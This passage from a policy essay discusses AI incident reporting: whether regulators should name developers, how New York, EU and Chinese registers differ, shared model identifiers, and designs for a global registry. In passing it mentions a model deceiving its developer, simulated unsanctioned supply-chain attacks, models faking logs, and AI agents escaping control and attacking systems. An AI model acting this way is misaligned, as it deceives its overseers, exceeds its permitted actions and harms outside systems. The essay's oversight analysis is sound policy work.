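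AISI does not always keep the models in its reports anonymous. Its reports on Zero Energy named both Astra models. In a post of 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach victims through software they rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's cooperation is voluntary, but six weeks after this unflattering post, AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. One case is limited evidence, but it suggests that a regulator can name a model without losing access to the next one.

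### Whether to name the company

The main complaint about California's annual report, which CalMatters raised before the law took effect, is that the public will not learn which AI models pose the threats it describes. A hospital choosing between Larkspur 2 and a rival cannot use a report that an unnamed model deceived its developer. Voters cannot judge whether the state is too lenient with a particular company. Anonymity is also unfair to careful developers, because every company on New York's list comes under suspicion for an incident that only one of them had.

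The case for anonymity is that companies will report more, and more frankly, if the press cannot link reports to them. The best evidence comes from air traffic control in Denmark. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected controllers from punishment for the mistakes they reported. Naviair, the country's air traffic service, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, serious incidents that controllers were already supposed to report, roughly tripled.

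The impressive Danish result supports only part of the argument. Parliament introduced confidentiality and protection from punishment together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the increase. The reform also protected individual controllers, who feared for their jobs, while the American state laws protect companies. Fenmoor's filing would still go to an office that can pass it to the attorney general, so leaving its name out of the public annual report would remove only some of its reasons to stay quiet.

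There is good evidence that naming companies works too. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety regulator named firms that had received large fines. After a press release, inspectors found about 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, because employers wanted to avoid being named themselves.

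In that study, government inspectors had found the violations, so an employer could not avoid publicity by keeping quiet. In Denmark, the regulator would often not have known about a mistake unless the controller reported it. Given this difference, it would be sensible for an AI regulator to name a company when it or someone else discovers an incident that the company should have reported, or when an incident harms outsiders, who have a right to know who was responsible. It should leave the name out when a company promptly reports a near miss that nobody else would have found.

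Such a rule would also leave regulators with less information to disguise. Large, unusual incidents that reach the newspapers are the hardest to anonymise, and in most of these cases the company should be named anyway. Small incidents are more numerous and more alike, so totals and case studies can conceal fairly well which companies they came from.

The attorneys general can already name a company by suing it, but naming one in the annual reports would require a change in the law, because both states require the information about incidents in those reports to be anonymised. California's legislature could consider that change in January 2027, when it can begin work on AB 1 and the incident rules in SB 53.

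## Connecting national registries into a global one

The same few frontier models are on sale in most of the world, but each government learns about them separately. New York, the EU and China all have some kind of register, but they record such different information that an official could not match one model's entries across them. Governments could fix that fairly easily with a shared identifier and a short public index. Exchanging confidential information is much harder, and international inspection is harder still.

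### What the existing registers contain

| Register | What it records | Who can see it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, large frontier developers | Names, addresses, owners and three contacts | The public gets a list of companies that have filed; contacts are for officials | Any information about models |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Models whose providers have notified the Commission, with their training compute | The Commission sees the notices; the public is supposed to get a list of models | The public list, so far |
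| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, the system's purpose and where it is on sale | Mostly the public; police and border uses go in a restricted part | The frontier model underneath, and probably most of the entries |
| China, algorithms and generative AI | The provider, the field of use and a self-assessment | The public sees names, providers and dates; officials see the assessments | Training compute, and models that companies do not offer to the public |

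New York's register belongs to the state's new AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the filing portal requires a login and that the state named no registrants when the portal opened.

The most detailed part of the form is about ownership. According to the New York State Senate's text, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more. If a foreign state's investment fund held 8% of Fenmoor, Fenmoor would have to disclose the stake to New York while it was privately held, but not after it listed its shares.

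The statute does not list a model's name or abilities among the items the statement must contain. But it requires the statement to include "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could arguably ask for a list of models without new legislation. A court might object if the office used that phrase to demand test results, which are nothing like the items the statute lists.

The EU's list ought to be the best starting point for a global registry, because it is the only one of the four that the law organises around frontier models. The law requires the European Commission to publish the list, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

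Officials probably have a working list of providers of models with systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that these providers received extra questions when the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, so the office must have had some idea of who they were. Publishing the names would reveal very little, since the companies advertise most of these models.

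The EU's other database covers applications, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems by up to 16 months. According to a Council of the EU document, no system counts as high-risk until the rules apply, so companies have none to register before then.

China's register is the oldest and by far the largest. In a 2024 review, McKernon and colleagues trace it to rules announced in 2021 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users. Providers of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to file basic facts and a self-assessment within ten days. Later rules extended the duty to software that generates images, voices and text. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the register, announced that providers had completed filings for 346 generative AI services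 by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier. The total is certainly much higher now.

McKernon and colleagues see the Chinese register mainly as a way to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. That limits its value to other governments, because a filing may show that a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics but not whether it can attack a computer network. China's generative AI rules also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public there, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally without filing anything.

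### Giving a model one identity

New York's registry would list only Larkspur 2's developer, Fenmoor AI. The EU's would record the model as one pretraining run, with every later version in the same entry. China's would list it as a named service if it were on sale there. To connect these records, governments need a shared identifier.

Other industries have solved this problem with unique identifiers. The US Food and Drug Administration gives them to medical devices and records each device's model and version, which McKernon and colleagues describe as a way to track products throughout their life. During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to work out which firms had dealings with Lehman Brothers, and the G20 later backed a 20-character code for companies called the Legal Entity Identifier. Approved organisations in many countries issue the codes, and a small foundation in Switzerland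 keeps the combined list, which anyone can search for free.

A model's identifier could combine the company's code, a number for the pretraining run and a version number. The version of Larkspur 2 that Fenmoor tested might be identified by Fenmoor's code followed by "07" and "2.0.3". The EU would file its records under the company and run, while American states would use all three parts. A regulator would need to issue the run number before training starts, because outsiders often cannot tell which releases come from the same run. The European Commission says that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

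Some models have more than one parent, for example if a developer merges two models or trains one on another's outputs. Their registry entries should list the identifiers of all the parents. A hash of the weights would identify the exact file.

The next step is to agree on common fields. Governments could do this fairly easily, starting with the fields in the specimen entry for Larkspur 2, but they also have to define each one in the same way. Suppose Fenmoor had used another 10^25 operations to generate private training examples. The EU counts those operations, so the total would be 1.26 × 10^26, which Fenmoor would round to 1.3 × 10^26. An American state might not count them, which would make the total 1.16 × 10^26. Software that compared the two entries would report a discrepancy of 12% even though both were correct. Each figure should therefore include a note of what it covers and how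 far the developer rounded it.

### Accepting another government's filing

If ten governments each demanded their own version of the same report, developers would spend a lot of time on paperwork and officials would receive ten slightly different accounts. People disagree about whether this has begun. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York's law for matching California's instead of adding to a patchwork, whereas the Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued that a second state law means "more friction, not more coherence". The two laws' definitions are nearly identical, which supports Carnegie, but developers still have to track two deadlines and, in New York, join a register.

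Mutual recognition would reduce this burden by letting a developer satisfy one government with a filing it has already made to another. The state laws contain a limited form of it. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal standards that are substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives the procedure for incident reports in that state:

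1. DIGIT designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are equivalent to New York's or stricter.
2. The developer tells DIGIT that it will follow the federal rules.
3. It sends DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities.
4. If it breaks the federal rules, it has broken New York's law too.

This is a good template because the state gives up its own form but keeps the information and the power to punish. But it covers only federal rules, so New York would have to amend its law before it could accept a filing made in Brussels. Even then, the EU's deadlines would be too long to qualify, since the Code of Practice allows ten days to report a death and New York allows 72 hours. Governments could more easily recognise each other's less urgent documents, such as model reports and safety frameworks, and leave the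 rules for urgent reports unchanged.

Confidential material needs stricter rules. Before a government sends a file abroad, it should get a written promise that the recipient will not share the file without permission or use it to help its own companies, and will exempt it from public records requests. The recipient should also log who reads the file and delete it on an agreed date. In most cases, it would be safer to let foreign officials read the file where it is. If 50 governments each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 64%.

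### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Keshav Narayan's September 2026 proposal is the closest thing to a working plan for exchanging confidential reports. Under it, New York would send its reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan cites the attack on Hugging Face as proof that models can be dangerous before a company releases them. Most states have no law entitling them to information about such models.

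New York probably already has the legal power to share reports outside the state. Its act lets DIGIT transmit incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk "to other governmental entities at their discretion", a phrase that is not limited to New York's own agencies. The office may consider how severe an incident is, whether the danger continues, whether other agencies need to coordinate, and any risk to trade secrets or security. Financial regulation may offer a channel for sharing, because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, and state financial regulators have long used shared systems to license mortgage lenders and other firms that operate across state lines.

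California would benefit from sharing even though it has its own law. If Fenmoor discovered an incident and both states' reporting deadlines ran from that day, New York would have a report within 3 days and California within 15, so sharing could give California's emergency officials up to 12 days' extra warning. A state with no frontier AI law would benefit much more. For example, its officials could tell local hospitals to check their networks after an incident involving a model the hospitals use.

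The plan has several limits:

- The power to share covers incident reports and internal-use summaries. It does not mention the ownership details in the register or the passages that developers redact from their published frameworks.
- New York can exempt a shared report from its own public-records law but not from another state's. A journalist in Texas could ask Texas for its copy, and the company would have to rely on whatever exceptions Texas law provides.
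- Financial regulators use the platform, but the officials who need the reports may work for an emergency agency or an attorney general. Somebody would have to give them accounts and restrict what everyone else can open.
- A summary that told New York nothing useful would tell 49 other states nothing useful.

New York could deal with the second problem by sending reports only to states that sign an agreement and have a suitable exemption. It might start with California, which already receives such reports, and add Illinois when its law takes effect in January 2027. DIGIT would also need staff to decide what to send. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Spangler also describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a federal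 task force to challenge state AI laws. If the task force succeeded against New York, the reports would stop and other states would have nothing to share.

The act does not expressly exclude foreign governments, but New York would be unwise to rely on its wording to exchange information with them. American courts generally leave foreign relations to the federal government, so an exchange with the EU or the UK would be much safer under a federal agreement.

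### Three designs for a global registry

A global registry could be a public index that points to national files, a shared store of confidential files for a group of trusted governments, or an international body that can inspect developers. The costs below are rough estimates.

| | Public index | Shared store | Inspection body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Identifier, developer, release date, compute range, and which governments have a file | Test results, incident reports and internal-use summaries | Declarations by member states, and inspectors' findings |
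| Host | The OECD, or a small foundation | A government institute, such as Britain's AISI | A new treaty organisation |
| Members | Any government with a register | Perhaps 5 to 15 governments with strong secrecy laws | Every country with major developers or data centres |
| Cost per year | $2 million to $5 million | $20 million to $50 million | $100 million or more |
| Weakest point | It contains only what national registers publish | One careless member can expose everyone's files | It needs the consent of the states it would inspect |

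The index would work like a library catalogue. A Brazilian official could look up Larkspur 2, see that the EU and California hold files on it, and ask them for more. It would be cheap to run, because there are so few frontier models that a dozen people could maintain it. McKernon and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which national governments run their own registries to common international standards. An index would not fix a national register that was empty or carelessly kept.

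With a shared store, officials could compare confidential results and might notice, for example, that three developers' models had all begun to fake their logs. The main expense is staff who can understand the files. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A shared store would need a team about the size of that unit and a secure network.

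Deciding which governments can join is the harder problem. Each new member adds knowledge but also another place from which the files could leak. A group limited to close allies would leave out China, which has some of the most capable developers.

Of the possible designs, only an inspection body could find out whether a government or company was lying. It would need powers similar to those the European Commission already has, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. But the Commission acts under laws that its member states have already accepted, whereas a global body would have to persuade the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their leading laboratories.

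The chemical weapons ban is the most encouraging precedent. The organisation that enforces it has 193 member states, about 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €80 million, and its inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants. But governments have also been slow and cautious. They spent more than a decade negotiating the treaty, which took effect in 1997. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

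### Four hard cases

Suppose Fenmoor trained a model in one country, ran it on computers in a second and sold it in a third. Each government might assume that another was overseeing the model. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International created a similar gap in oversight by splitting its business between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands so that no regulator saw the whole bank. Regulators shut it down in 1991 after discovering massive fraud.

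Banking regulators now form "colleges" for large international banks, in which the home country's regulator leads and the others share what they know. A shared store would support the same arrangement for AI, and the index would at least show which countries were involved. EU rules already cover some of these models, because the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market, at least where that use is essential to a product or service for people in the EU or affects their rights. That could cover a model in Texas that Fenmoor used to run its European service, but probably not one used only for research.

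Most forms of control fail once a model is openly released, because nobody can recall the weights after people have downloaded them. The index is the most useful of the three here. The weights are no longer secret, so anyone could compute a file's hash, look up the model and read the test results. But changing even one weight would change the hash, so the index would have to rely on people who modify a model to name its parent, which criminals would not do. Inspection can help only before the release, so governments should ask developers to register an open model at least a few weeks in advance. Several institutes could then test it while the developer can still change its mind.

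None of the designs would cover a secret military model well. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, and major powers are unlikely to disclose their best cyber weapons to a committee. At most, states might agree to declare confidentially how many very large training runs they have carried out, without describing the resulting models. Inspectors could compare that number with the chips and electricity in known data centres. A large enough gap would justify questions, but a state could hide a training run among civilian ones or do the final military training on a small cluster.

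A state that refuses to join would still want its companies to sell abroad, so members could require registration for every frontier model on their markets, wherever the developer is based. The EU does part of this by requiring foreign providers to appoint an EU representative before they offer a model there. Members could also write entries for models whose developers refuse to register, using public information and their own tests, like those American evaluators ran on China's Kimi K3. Neither method covers a model kept inside a non-member country. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, and with North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

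The index works fairly well in three of these cases and costs the least. The inspection body would be far more useful in the military case if it existed, but the states with the most to hide would be the slowest to join.

### Informing rivals or reassuring them

Disclosure can lead rival states, like rival companies, to develop AI faster, or it can reassure them. A registry reassures them more if someone can check that it is accurate.

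Suppose one country believes there is a 30% chance that another is secretly letting AI systems train their successors without human approval. If the second country files a form denying it, the first learns almost nothing, because a cheat would file the same form. Now suppose that inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and would never accuse an honest country. If they visit and find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to

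(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If half of all cheats would use a site unknown to inspectors, inspectors would catch only 40% of cheats. A clean report would then reduce the estimated chance of cheating to about 20%. That is still an improvement, but perhaps not enough to persuade a nervous government to slow down.

Countries can choose to share facts that reassure other countries but reveal little sensitive information. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, required each side to exchange figures on its weapons twice a year and accept up to 18 inspections annually, but not to hand over its warhead designs. For AI, countries would similarly disclose whether people approve each training run, how many large runs took place and whether the developer had lost control of a model. They would not share training methods or details of unreleased abilities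 abroad. Such arrangements are fragile, however. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Serious accidents are the best place to start, because rivals have a shared interest in hearing about them. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments on both sides of the Cold War had negotiated a convention that requires countries to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar convention for AI could require a government to report that AI agents had escaped and were attacking systems abroad, and to explain how to recognise them and whom to contact, but not how they escaped. Such a notice might still reveal that the country had unusually capable models, but the countries under attack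 would already have begun to find that out.

### The OECD framework and the Manchester Compact

The closest thing to a global disclosure system today is a voluntary one run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to show how companies apply it. Companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

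The OECD is a sensible home for the public index because it already hosts the framework, which has a website and a set of questions that governments in several regions have accepted. But the questions cover companies rather than particular models, the answers are mostly prose, and the OECD does not check them. A company can give an impressive account of its risk management without disclosing a single test result. The OECD would need to add a page for each model, with an identifier and a few compulsory fields. In the same month, it published a common format for reporting AI incidents, which has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and could replace the short forms that the American states use.

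China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. In July 2025 it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Two rival indexes would be inconvenient but tolerable if both used the same identifiers.

In a statement published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An advantage of this plan is that the G20 includes both rivals, the United States and China, as well as the EU.

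The Compact is so far only a list of subjects, and there are reasons to doubt that it will become a binding text. CSIS observes that international AI meetings have moved away from safety and towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Washington also opposes regulation. In September a White House official told Newsday, in reference to New York, that the most restrictive states should not dictate national AI policy, and the administration is unlikely to accept restrictions proposed by Britain. Britain's position is also awkward because it would be asking other countries to require disclosures that British law does not. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

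CSIS does see some common ground between American state bills and international approaches, which share core priorities. Britain would probably do best to aim for a few specific commitments, such as a shared model identifier, a contact in each government who can be reached at night, and a duty to warn other countries when an AI system that has escaped control threatens them. None of these would require a government to reveal a model's design or admit an inspector.
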